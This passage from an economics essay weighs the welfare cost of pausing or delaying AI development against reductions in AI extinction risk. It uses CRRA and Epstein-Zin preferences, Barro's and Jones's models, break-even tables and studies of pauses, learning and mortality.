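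The interest rate also needs to be chosen carefully. Clancy's fuller calculation, as Coefficient Giving explains it, finds the cash transfers that would leave people equally well off in each year, then works out how large a fund would be needed today to pay for them at a market interest rate. In an economy growing at 10 percent, the rate consistent with ρ = 2 percent would be 12 percent with log utility and 22 percent with γ = 2. At an ordinary rate of 5 percent, the fund needed to compensate people for a delay to an endless boost would grow without limit as the horizon lengthened.

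These corrections weaken Krier's point about poverty the least, because with γ = 2 an extra dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone who consumes a tenth as much as another person.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes a stronger version of the argument, comparing a pause in AI today to a pause in electricity in 1880. It argues that as AI comes to account for a larger share of growth, stopping it would mean stopping nearly all improvement in living standards. In the formula, this is a claim that g0 would fall below 2 percent. Jones raises the gloomier possibility that AI will only keep growth from slowing, as electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have done, since none of them pushed American growth above its 2 percent trend. Growth without AI would then also fall below 2 percent, and a delay could be costly even if AI never made growth accelerate. If growth without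 AI were 1 percent, for example, a year's delay would cost about 1 percent of consumption at all dates.

Forethought's essay on advancing progress challenges the assumption that the future goes on for ever. If humanity will end on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, then a year's delay replaces a year at the final standard of living with an extra year at today's, which could be a great loss. But progress might itself cause the end, through a technology that leads to extinction soon after it is invented. In that case a year's delay also postpones the end by a year, so people get every year they would have had plus one more. Models with an endless future don't account for these effects, and neither do the formulas above.

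### A pause that leaves existing models in use

A one-year pause in developing AI is not the same as a one-year delay in its economic benefits. Guthmann (2026), writing in September in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked what would happen if companies stopped or heavily slowed training frontier models but everyone could keep using the existing ones. He wanted to know how much this would lower the growth of GDP and of AI capabilities over one year, five years or longer. He imagined that models as capable as Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra were free to download. Teams could still fine-tune them each year with perhaps a hundredth of the computing power used to train them. They could also improve the software around the models, run data centers more efficiently, and reorganise companies to make better use of AI. He had seen no good analysis of the question and offered no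 estimate of his own.

The delay formula can include such an estimate once one exists. If existing models kept providing a share s of AI's boost to growth during the pause, the permanent gap would shrink from (g1 − g0)D to (1 − s)(g1 − g0)D. If s were one half, a one-year pause would cost about 4 percent of consumption at all dates under log utility, or two years of today's consumption instead of four.

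The share is probably high at first. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms barely use AI, which suggests that existing models can still deliver many gains, and Karger and colleagues note that even powerful technologies can take decades to reshape an economy. The share would presumably fall as companies ran out of new uses for the same models, so the fifth year of a pause could cost more than the first. How much of the loss became permanent would also depend on whether developers could use the computing power they gained during the pause to catch up afterwards.

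## Dislike of risk and dislike of waiting are different parameters

The formulas for the cost of a delay use γ, although they involve no risk. CRRA utility uses γ for both dislike of risk and dislike of waiting, so anyone who sets it at 4 because people fear economic collapse also assumes that extra consumption is worth very little to people who will be rich anyway.

### Two choices

Suppose someone can either consume $60,000 a year for life or flip a coin. Tails gives them $40,000 a year for life, and heads gives them some larger amount each year for life. With γ = 4, they would refuse the flip however large the heads amount was, because utility has a ceiling and an even chance of reaching it doesn't make up for an even chance of living on a third less. That choice is cautious, but many people might agree with it.

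The other alternative, which involves no risk, is to consume $40,000 a year for the first half of the person's remaining life and a larger amount for the second half. Leaving impatience aside, CRRA utility with γ = 4 again implies that no amount is large enough. This is much harder to believe, since students training for a well-paid profession make roughly this trade.

The answers match because CRRA utility averages the same curve, u(c), in both cases. The weights of one half are probabilities in the coin flip and shares of a lifetime in the certain case. If the certain case had its own parameter, θ, equal to 0.5, a later income of $84,000 would be enough, and the same person could still refuse every version of the coin flip.

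### What Epstein-Zin preferences change

Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, separated the two attitudes by valuing the future in two steps. Let J be the value of a person's whole future, expressed as a steady level of consumption. The first step converts next year's uncertain J into a certain amount that the person would find just as good:

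m_t = [E(J_(t+1)^(1−γ))]^(1/(1−γ)).

The second step combines that amount with this year's consumption:

J_t^(1−θ) = (1−β)c_t^(1−θ) + β·m_t^(1−θ).

Risk aversion appears only in the first step and the timing parameter only in the second. If the future is certain, m is next year's J, and γ drops out. If θ equals γ, the exponents cancel and the result is CRRA utility. *Optimal post-retirement investment under longevity risk in collective funds* (2024) interprets the timing parameter as satiation, meaning how quickly extra consumption within one period loses value. The argument that a delay does little harm because the people who miss out will be rich relies on this property.

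Households' dislike of risk and dislike of waiting seem to vary separately. *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences* (Calvet, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) estimated both from the savings and investments of 4,264 groups of Swedish households between 1999 and 2007. Typical risk aversion was about 7.5, while the median elasticity was 0.70, which corresponds to a θ of about 1.4. Under CRRA utility, the most risk-averse groups would always have the lowest elasticity, but the correlation between the two was only −0.09. The sample excludes households without risky investments, and the elasticity estimates are imprecise for some groups, but a single parameter fits these results badly.

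### Why Barro and Lucas chose different values

Barro objects to CRRA utility because, with γ above 1, it implies that share prices rise when the economy becomes more dangerous. Danger has two opposing effects on share prices. It makes future payouts less attractive, which lowers prices, but it also makes people want to save more in case they are poor later, which raises them. The second effect is stronger when θ is above 1. With γ and θ both at 4, ending disasters in Barro's model would cut share prices by more than 40 percent, from about 21 to 12 times the yearly payout. With γ at 4 and θ at 0.5, his baseline, ending disasters would raise share prices by about 15 percent, which fits the usual view that uncertainty depresses the stock market.

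This argument counts against a θ of 4 more than it supports a θ of 0.5. Barro notes that companies borrow, which makes their shares riskier. If debt is half the value of equity, a higher chance of disaster lowers share prices for any θ below about 2.8. He also acknowledges that average returns and share prices can't identify θ and ρ separately. With γ at 4, his model produces the same returns with a θ of 0.5 and a ρ of 5.2 percent as with a θ of 4 and a ρ of 2.7 percent.

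Lucas argues for a γ near 1 partly by comparing interest rates across countries. Under his formula, r = ρ + γg, a country that grows 4 percentage points faster than another should have an interest rate 10 points higher if γ is 2.5, but only 4 points higher if γ is 1. Lucas observed that the actual interest-rate gaps between fast-growing economies such as Taiwan and mature ones such as the United States are much smaller than a γ of 2.5 implies.

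This evidence concerns how people trade consumption now for consumption later. In Epstein-Zin preferences it bears on θ, and Lucas explains that risk aversion can then take whatever value is needed to explain share returns. He cites Tallarini's finding that, with an elasticity of 1, attitudes to risk have almost no effect on total output, consumption and investment. Lucas's value near 1 and Barro's value of 4 are therefore compatible, because Lucas's describes dislike of waiting and Barro's describes dislike of risk.

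### The cost of delay with Barro's preferences

Suppose AI permanently raises growth from 2 to 5 percent a year but arrives one year late, causing a permanent level loss. The delay formulas still apply, with θ in place of γ. The table shows results first with ρ fixed at Barro's 5.2 percent, then with the ρ he pairs with each θ to keep asset returns the same.

| θ | Present-consumption cost, ρ = 5.2% | Whole-path cost, ρ = 5.2% | Barro's matching ρ | Present-consumption cost at that ρ |
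|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.09 years | 3.0% | 5.2% | 1.09 years |
| 1 | 0.56 years | 3.0% | 4.8% | 0.61 years |
| 4 | 0.14 years | 2.8% | 2.7% | 0.16 years |

Measured in today's consumption, the delay costs nearly eight times as much with θ at 0.5 as with θ at 4. Risk aversion (γ) does not affect these figures because both paths are certain. Even if both paths are exposed to Barro's disasters, a γ of 4 lowers the cost with θ at 0.5 only from 1.09 to about 0.9 years of today's consumption.

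The cost of disaster risk, by contrast, depends more on γ than on θ. Raising γ from 1 to 4 increases Barro's estimate about fivefold, while lowering θ from 4 to 0.5 increases it by less than half. Obstfeld (1994), in *Evaluating Risky Consumption Paths*, explains why θ still matters. Risk aversion determines how much each year's risk hurts, but when shocks last, the total harm also depends on how people weight different years, and those weights depend partly on their attitude to timing.

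It is therefore inconsistent to cite Barro's estimate that disaster risk costs 20 percent or more of output, which requires a γ of about 4, and then use the same 4 in the delay formula to argue that waiting for AI does little harm. The people in Barro's model strongly dislike the risk of collapse, but they are quite willing to consume later in life if they can consume more. They value future growth highly, so postponing it costs them more than a year of today's consumption. Someone could consistently set both parameters at 4, but would then have to accept that ending disasters would make the stock market fall.

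Climate economists face the same choice. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a planner who wants both a high elasticity for decisions over long horizons and high risk aversion for unlikely climate disasters. In their work on AI, Growiec and Prettner use a single parameter for both. They suggest that values of 1 or below could represent a world in which a few people with unusually little fear of risk decide whether to deploy AI. But lowering the parameter in their model also makes future growth more valuable, which strengthens the case for AI for a reason unrelated to those people's attitude to risk.

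A low θ can also make the cost of delay infinite when growth is very fast. With θ at 0.5, utility grows half as fast as consumption. If AI raised growth to 10 percent permanently, a one-year delay would cost 39 years of today's consumption. At 10.4 percent, utility would grow by 5.2 percent a year, as fast as ρ discounts it, and the sum of discounted utility would diverge. It diverges because the calculation assumes that the boost never ends. If growth were 10 percent for twenty years and then returned to 2 percent, the delay would cost about 1.5 years of today's consumption.

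Economists disagree widely about the elasticity, 1/θ. Hall (1988), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, found no strong evidence in American data that it is above zero. Barro argues that such estimates are biased towards zero because interest rates often move when uncertainty changes, so he uses Gruber's tax-based value of about 2. But *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches* (Best, Cloyne and colleagues, 2018) also avoids relying on market-wide movements in interest rates, and it finds an elasticity of only about 0.1. It studies how borrowers respond to jumps in mortgage rates at certain loan sizes relative to the home's value. With ρ at 5.2 percent, the welfare cost of the delay is 1.09 years at Gruber's value and about 0.05 years, or less than three weeks, at Best and colleagues' value.

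### When the gain itself is uncertain

Risk aversion matters again if nobody knows how much AI will add to growth. Suppose AI is equally likely to raise growth to 8 percent or leave it at 2 percent, and people find out which only when it arrives. With θ at 0.5 and ρ at 5.2 percent, a one-year delay costs 1.7 years of today's consumption if risk aversion, γ, is 1, but only 0.24 years if γ is 4. Very risk-averse people give most weight to the case in which AI adds nothing, and in that case the delay costs nothing. If AI's benefits came mainly in bad times, greater risk aversion would make the delay more costly.

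A γ of 4 can legitimately make the cost of delay look small in this way, but the effect depends on uncertainty about the gain, not on how rich people will be. As a side effect, Epstein-Zin preferences also count finding out a year later as a cost, which accounts for almost all of the 0.24 years. If people learned today how much AI would add, and only the gain came late, the cost would be less than a day of today's consumption.

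When γ is greater than θ, people with these preferences want to learn their future early, even if they can't act on the information. *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) calculates how much consumption they would give up to do so. In Barro's disaster model, they would permanently give up around 20 percent to learn almost immediately which disasters were coming, without preventing any of them. They would give up only slightly more, about 25 percent, to remove all economic risk. Epstein and colleagues doubt that real people would give up so much for information they couldn't use, and they suggest that economists should judge parameter values partly by whether the figures they imply are plausible.

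An experiment by Thomas Meissner and Philipp Pfeiffer supports these doubts. About 40 percent of the participants didn't care how early they learned the outcome, according to *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026). Across all participants, those whose other preferences implied they should pay the most for early news tended to pay less.

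Kubler and colleagues examine an older alternative that removes this side effect. It uses γ to convert uncertain consumption at each future date into an equivalent certain amount, then uses θ to combine those amounts across dates. People with these preferences may make plans they later want to change, but this problem disappears under certain conditions, such as when investment returns have the same odds every year regardless of what happened before. If growth is also independent from year to year, as in Barro's model, the alternative produces the same asset returns as Epstein-Zin preferences and the same 24 percent cost of disaster risk. Barro's estimate therefore doesn't depend on people being willing to pay for early news. For the uncertain AI gain, with γ at 4, the alternative gives a one-year delay a cost of about 0.19 years of today's consumption, whether people learn the outcome now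 or when AI arrives.

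## AI catastrophe as the disaster and delay as the insurance premium

The formulas for the welfare cost of a delay count only what people lose by waiting, but most proposals to slow AI aim to prevent something far worse than slow growth. The delay is then like an insurance premium, a sure loss accepted to make a disaster less likely. Here the disaster is an AI catastrophe instead of the wars and depressions in Barro's data. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much a year of waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe.

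### Windfalls and disasters

AI might bring an enormous windfall or an enormous disaster. Barro left windfalls out of his model because they matter less than disasters to risk-averse people. In 14 of the 19 OECD countries he checked, growth rates between 1880 and 2005 also had a longer tail of bad years than of good ones.

With γ = 4, permanently losing half of one's consumption does eight times as much harm as permanently doubling it does good. The ceiling on utility makes an even more lopsided case possible. Imagine a gamble with even odds, in which consumption either becomes infinite or falls for good by a fraction b. If consumption starts at 1, the infinite outcome adds 1/(γ−1), which is all the utility left below the ceiling. The fall takes away [(1−b)^(1−γ) − 1]/(γ−1). The two cancel when (1−b)^(1−γ) = 2, which gives

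b = 1 − 2^(−1/(γ−1)).

With γ = 2, b is 50 percent. With γ = 3 it is 29 percent, the average size of Barro's sixty disasters, and with γ = 4 it is 21 percent. A person with Barro's level of risk aversion would refuse an even chance of unlimited wealth if the other possible outcome were a permanent loss the size of the American Great Depression. A person with γ at 1 or below would accept the gamble for any loss short of total.

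Because the gamble is between permanent levels of consumption, only risk aversion matters. With Epstein-Zin preferences, the answer would be the same for any θ.

### Putting a value on survival

If we treat extinction as consumption falling to zero, Barro's formula gives an infinite loss whenever γ is 1 or more, so even the slightest risk of extinction outweighs everything else. Jones avoids this by setting the utility of death at zero and adding a constant to the utility of the living, but he needs evidence to decide how large the constant should be.

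He takes it from the value that Americans place on safety. A typical figure is $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with about 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. In his notation,

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c) = 6

at today's consumption. With γ = 2, this means that people already have 6 of the 7 units of utility a year that they could ever have. Infinite consumption would add only a sixth to what they have now, while extinction would take all of it.

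In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by a proportion g for each year that it runs, and each year it has a probability δ of killing everyone. Running it for one more year costs δ × v(c) and gains g, so people should keep going until

v(c) = g/δ.

Population size and the discount rate both cancel because extinction and growth affect the same people over the same future. If g is 10 percent and v(c) is 6, the AI is worth starting only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7 percent.

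If the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, people should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With log utility, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and humanity has faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the value of life rises much faster as people get richer, so they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, they should never start in either case.

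Jones points out that poorer people would accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them relative to their lives. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption and, by the same rule, would accept a risk of up to 4 percent a year for 10 percent growth. A single risk limit for the whole world would therefore be too strict for some people and too loose for others.

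Jones's second model is closer to the choice between having AI and never having it. Consumption grows at 2 percent a year without AI and at 10 percent with it, and AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The net discount rate is 2 percent, half of it from ordinary mortality. The table shows the risk cutoff for this case and for a singularity that immediately makes consumption infinite. It leaves out any effect of AI on ordinary death rates, and including that effect can make the cutoffs much higher.

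| γ | Risk cutoff with 10 percent growth | Risk cutoff with a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

With γ = 2, people lack one-seventh of the utility they could have, and ordinary growth would eventually supply half of that, after discounting. A singularity is therefore worth an extinction risk of at most one-fourteenth, or 7.1 percent. With γ at 1 or below, people would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer values of γ above 1.

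### The break-even risk reduction

These cutoffs apply to forfeiture. A one-year delay gives up much less, so it can pay for itself by removing a much smaller risk.

Let L be the loss from a one-year delay if AI turns out to be safe, and let B be the discounted value of everything that happens after the delay if humanity survives. A delay that lowers the probability of extinction by x gains x × B. It breaks even when

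x = L/B.

Jones's parameters match those of the earlier illustration, so L is the cost already calculated for a permanent level loss. The calculation of B starts with the value of being alive. Each year of life is worth six years of consumption, and an endless future discounted at 2 percent is worth 50 years today, so the total is 300 years of consumption. Growth adds about 240 more years with log utility, but only about 35 with γ = 2 and 9 with γ = 4.

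| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, in years of today's consumption | 3.96 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| B, in years of today's consumption | 540 | 335 | 309 |
| Break-even risk reduction if the initial risk is small (percentage points) | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Break-even risk reduction if the initial risk is 5 percent (percentage points) | 0.64 | 0.10 | none needed |
| Initial risk above which a delay pays without making AI any safer | 40% | 10% | 4% |

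With γ = 2, then, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction from, say, 1 percent to 0.8 percent.

The last two rows include another benefit of waiting. If AI would kill everyone at launch, delaying it by a year gives people another year of life, and they miss no gains because there would have been none. With an initial risk of δ, this benefit is worth δ × (Y + L), where Y is the value of the year before launch, about 5.95 years of consumption. The break-even reduction becomes [L − δ(Y + L)]/B. This assumes that the danger begins only at launch and that nobody else launches in the meantime.

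Greater curvature lowers the break-even figure by reducing the premium, even though it also reduces the value of survival. Between γ = 1 and γ = 4, the loss from waiting shrinks by a factor of more than 16, while the value of survival falls by a little over 40 percent. The premium depends on θ and not on risk aversion, so someone who shares Barro's θ of 0.5 can't use the γ = 4 column.

How fast AI makes the economy grow also matters more when γ is low. If growth rose to 5 percent instead of 10, the break-even reduction for a small initial risk would be 0.36 points with log utility and 0.13 with γ = 2. If growth rose to 30 percent, the figures would be 1.3 and 0.25.

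A catastrophe could also leave people alive. Suppose it permanently cut consumption by 60 percent, close to the largest fall in Barro's data, and returned growth to 2 percent a year. To be worthwhile, the delay would then have to remove about 1.6 percentage points of risk with γ = 1, 1.3 with γ = 2 and 0.4 with γ = 4. These figures are higher because the disaster is less severe, but they don't depend on what a year of life is worth.

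Under the whole-path measure with log utility, people who had AI would give up about 10 percent of their consumption at every date to remove one percentage point of extinction risk, and about 20 percent to remove two points. Barro's abstract gives a similar figure, about 20 percent of output, for ending ordinary economic disasters.

### Estimates of what safety is worth

*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds a six-month pause to Jones's model. In this version, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year while it runs and has a 1 percent yearly risk of causing extinction. The economy grows at 2 percent a year during the pause, and safety work lowers the later risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent a year. After the pause, society chooses how long to run the AI.

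The pause raised welfare only if curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the yearly risk fell by the full tenth. The largest gain was 3.27 percent, while the losses were around 0.4 percent.

This seems to conflict with the break-even table, where higher curvature makes a delay easier to justify. Part of the explanation is that people in Houlden's model can also limit the danger by switching the AI off sooner. Those with high curvature run it only briefly, so they face little total risk. Cutting a 1 percent yearly risk by a tenth lowers the total risk by about 2.7 percentage points over 40 years, but by less than half a point over four. The break-even table instead assumes a single risk at launch, which nobody can reduce by stopping early. That seems to better describe a system that people could not switch off.

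Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, assuming that each year of pausing lowered the risk by 10 or 20 percent. At first he found that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported that an error had made his code stop at local optima. With the corrected code, pausing is also optimal for some other parameter values. The error did not affect the six-month results, though Houlden warns against taking any of the numbers literally.

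Society could also spend money to reduce the risk from AI. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given and starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans then gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

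In his model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1−s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With what Jones considers cautious values (0.01, 1 percent and 180 years of consumption), the right-hand side is 1.8 percent. In his full baseline calculation, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

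Jones counts only people alive today. In his baseline, each percentage point of risk is worth about 1.2 years of consumption to them, compared with 3.35 years in the break-even calculation for γ = 2, which includes later generations. At Jones's value, a one-year delay costing 0.65 years of consumption would have to remove about half a percentage point of risk to break even, instead of 0.2. The required reduction would be somewhat smaller if people also cared less about growth after their own deaths.

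His baseline can also be used to estimate roughly what the same protection would cost without a delay. It assumes a 1 percent risk, half of which can be removed, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Cutting the risk by 0.2 percentage points would then take about 7 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or roughly three-quarters of a year's GDP in total. This is close to the cost of a one-year delay with γ = 2. The effectiveness of the spending is a guess, so we can't tell which is cheaper, but a delay should be compared with other ways of reducing the risk.

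Growiec and Prettner reach far more cautious conclusions than Jones. With curvature of 2, a 3 percent discount rate and growth of 30 percent, they find that society should develop transformative AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below about one in 100,000. Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 8 percent for the same curvature, discount rate and growth rates.

Nearly all of the difference comes from how they value life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With log utility, a year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption, which is not far from Jones's 6. With a curvature of 2, it is worth about 47,000 years, or nearly $2 billion. The one-in-100,000 cutoff therefore depends on a value of life far higher than anyone's behaviour implies.

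In their results for log utility, with the same discount and growth rates, society would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent. It would even accept certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after AI took over. Yet people who already had safe AI would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, 10 percent growth and a 2 percent discount rate, the same method gives about two-thirds. Log utility makes people willing to gamble for AI, but also to give up much of their consumption for safety, because they have so much future consumption to lose.

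### Whether a pause makes AI safer

All of these calculations assume that waiting or spending reduces the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines when a pause would do so. In his model, an AI company divides a growing supply of computing power among serving customers, improving its models and researching safety. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its probability per month is approximately

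[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h is the danger of operating a model of that capability, which builds up month by month. The term k is the danger of each step to a stronger model, which depends on how far capability advances, not on how long it takes. Slower progress therefore increases the total danger from h and leaves the total from k unchanged. A delay can still reduce overall risk if people learn enough about safety in the meantime.

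A month's pause is worthwhile when the knowledge it produces, multiplied by all the danger still ahead, exceeds the danger of running the current model for that month. Pausing is therefore worthwhile early on, when the current model is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead, but not later, when the current model is itself dangerous and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

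Gan illustrates this with judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance to 40 percent, or to 15 percent if the company moves its research computing power to safety. A pause that starts after month 15.9, with the usual amount of safety research, makes matters worse.

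These numbers are not evidence that pauses work, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that the first pause would lower the risk to 40 percent, in line with the forecasters' judgment. He says nobody has measured that productivity. If its true value is less than 57 percent of the one he chose, no policy can both keep the monthly danger below the limit he considers and limit the delay to a year.

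He also works out what happens if safety research achieves nothing. Slowing development then raises the probability of catastrophe, by 5.4 percentage points in one example, because the company spends longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones. With a fixed amount of computing power, a full pause would also only increase exposure to the risk.

But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the company can move faster when it resumes and spends less time with its most dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody learns anything about safety. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability.

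This catching up also reduces the welfare loss from a pause. By Gan's formula, a 12-month pause at the start delays the company's reaching the final level of capability by only about five months. A pause may therefore cause less than half the welfare loss of a delay of the same length. However, the result assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the danger per month from each step. If rapid progress is more dangerous than that, the faster development after a pause could cancel the benefit, which critics of pauses call the overhang problem.

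Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is 5 to 10 percent. The break-even table shows that, if the risk is 5 percent, a one-year delay would need to remove about an eighth of it to be worthwhile with log utility, and about a fiftieth with γ = 2. If Gan's 12-month pause had the same proportional effect on a 5 percent risk as on his 75 percent one, it would remove nearly half. The delay would still be worthwhile if safety research were only a third as productive as he assumes. Under log utility, it would not be worthwhile if the year produced almost no useful research.

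### Learning before adopting

Waiting might also help people find out whether AI is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. A sector should adopt only when the immediate gain exceeds the product of the yearly chance of discovering the harm, the chance of being stuck with the technology, and the loss from being stuck.

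As time passes without bad news, people become more confident that the technology is safe. Suppose they initially see a 10 percent chance that it is harmful, and that if it is, they would discover this at a rate of 10 percent a year. After one year without bad news, that chance falls to 9.1 percent, and after ten it falls to 3.9 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and speed up only once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

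They assume people are indifferent to risk, so this result doesn't depend on a high γ. They also find that when potential damage is large, faster growth of the new technology can justify slower adoption. Faster growth makes the technology more capable, so it can do more damage. It also makes a short delay matter less, since most of the benefits lie further in the future.

The second reason applies only to delays in using AI. In their model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone has adopted it. A sector that waits five years gets the same technology as everyone else when it switches, so it can recover from the delay. A pause in developing AI would hold back the technology itself and could cause a permanent level loss. Their case for waiting therefore supports restrictions on where people use AI more strongly than it supports a halt to training new models.

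Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the dangers at the same rate however widely they use the technology. Their reason is that people can recognise many possible misuses before adoption is widespread. In the example above, waiting a year gives people about a 0.95 percent chance of discovering the harm before they are exposed to it. For an extinction risk, that chance would justify the delay in every column of the break-even table. If people could discover the harm only by using the technology, they would learn nothing about it by waiting a year.

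Joshua Gans (2024) also studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. A summary of his work, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, concludes that the case for a pause depends on learning about the harms during it, and that without such learning there is no alternative to pressing ahead unless people are already very worried. The break-even table gives thresholds for that worry. A delay that teaches nothing and makes AI no safer is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is above about 40 percent with log utility, 10 percent with γ = 2 or 4 percent with γ = 4.

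## Deaths during the delay

Lucas and Barro count only consumption. In Barro's data, a war that cuts output per person by 40 percent is a 40 percent disaster however many people it kills, and he acknowledged that counting deaths would raise his estimates. Leaving out deaths could matter even more for a delay to AI, because AI might cure diseases that are killing people now. Even if consumption eventually catches up after a delay, people who die before then won't benefit.

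In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2021) measure deaths and lost consumption on the same scale. Their main example is a pandemic. The Spanish flu of 1918–19 killed 4 to 5 percent of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on the survivors' consumption, so a calculation like Barro's would show almost no loss from it. Their model therefore includes both catastrophes that lower everyone's consumption and catastrophes that kill a random share of the population. They value a life by how much money people accept in return for small risks of death, which usually puts the value of a life at 3 to 10 times lifetime income.

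Losing 5 percent of the population does more harm than cutting everyone's consumption by 5 percent, because people who consume less can give up the things they value least. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, the death of 1 percent of the population does about as much harm as a permanent 6 percent cut in everyone's consumption. Martin and Pindyck estimate that people would give up more than 10 percent of their consumption every year to eliminate major pandemics. They also think that the deaths in the major wars of the past century probably did more harm than the lost consumption. If so, Barro's method leaves out more than half of the harm from those wars.

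### Longer life and the risk cutoff

Jones also calculates his risk cutoffs for an AI that raises growth to 10 percent and cuts the ordinary death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which extends life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 percent with γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent with γ = 3.

The jump is so large because utility has a ceiling. In Jones's model with γ = 2, infinite consumption starting today would raise the value of the future by only about 8 percent, while halving the death rate with no extra growth would raise it by about 35 percent. An extra year of life adds a full year's utility, however rich the person is. Jones describes longer life as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change a person's chance of being alive.

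Lower discounting strengthens this result. Jones shows this for a singularity with γ = 2 by lowering the discount rate about 1.5 percentage points. If AI has no effect on death rates, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent.

The 91 percent figure depends on population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and with almost no discounting, the extra people outweigh nearly everything else. He also gives an example without this permanent growth, in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long. A planner who didn't discount the future would still accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

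### A one-year delay with deaths included

If AI would halve the death rate as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.66 percentage points to break even with γ = 2, up from about 0.20. The next table shows how the earlier results change. In each cell, the arrow points from the result without the lower death rate to the result with it.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
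|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a one-year delay, in years of today's consumption | 3.96 → 9.46 | 0.65 → 2.95 | 0.24 → 2.33 |
| Break-even risk reduction if the initial risk is small (percentage points) | 0.73 → 1.14 | 0.20 → 0.66 | 0.08 → 0.56 |
| Break-even risk reduction if the initial risk is 5 percent (percentage points) | 0.64 → 1.05 | 0.10 → 0.56 | none → 0.46 |
| Initial risk above which a delay pays without making AI any safer | 40% → 61% | 10% → 33% | 4% → 28% |

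During the year of waiting, 1 percent of people die instead of 0.5 percent, so the population is half a percent smaller at every later date. To make up for this, the delay has to raise everyone's chance of having a future by half a percentage point. With γ = 2, it has to raise that chance by about another 0.15 points to make up for the lost growth. This is slightly less than the original 0.20 because longer lives make the future that the delay protects more valuable.

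Deaths add the same half point for every γ, and this would hardly change if AI boosted growth for only twenty years. The welfare cost of a delay therefore no longer falls almost to zero when γ is high. Deaths account for about nine-tenths of the break-even figure with γ = 4, compared with a little under half with log utility.

Under log utility, counting deaths raises the whole-path measure of the delay's cost from 8.2 to about 15 percent of consumption. That percentage is harder to interpret than Lucas's or Barro's, because the extra consumption would go to survivors and can't compensate the people who died.

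Lower discounting affects a short delay differently from the choice between AI and no AI. With Jones's lower rate, γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, society would accept a 91 percent risk of extinction rather than never have AI. But the break-even reduction in extinction risk for a one-year delay falls from 0.66 to 0.51 percentage points, because about half a percent of the population still dies during that year, however valuable the future is.

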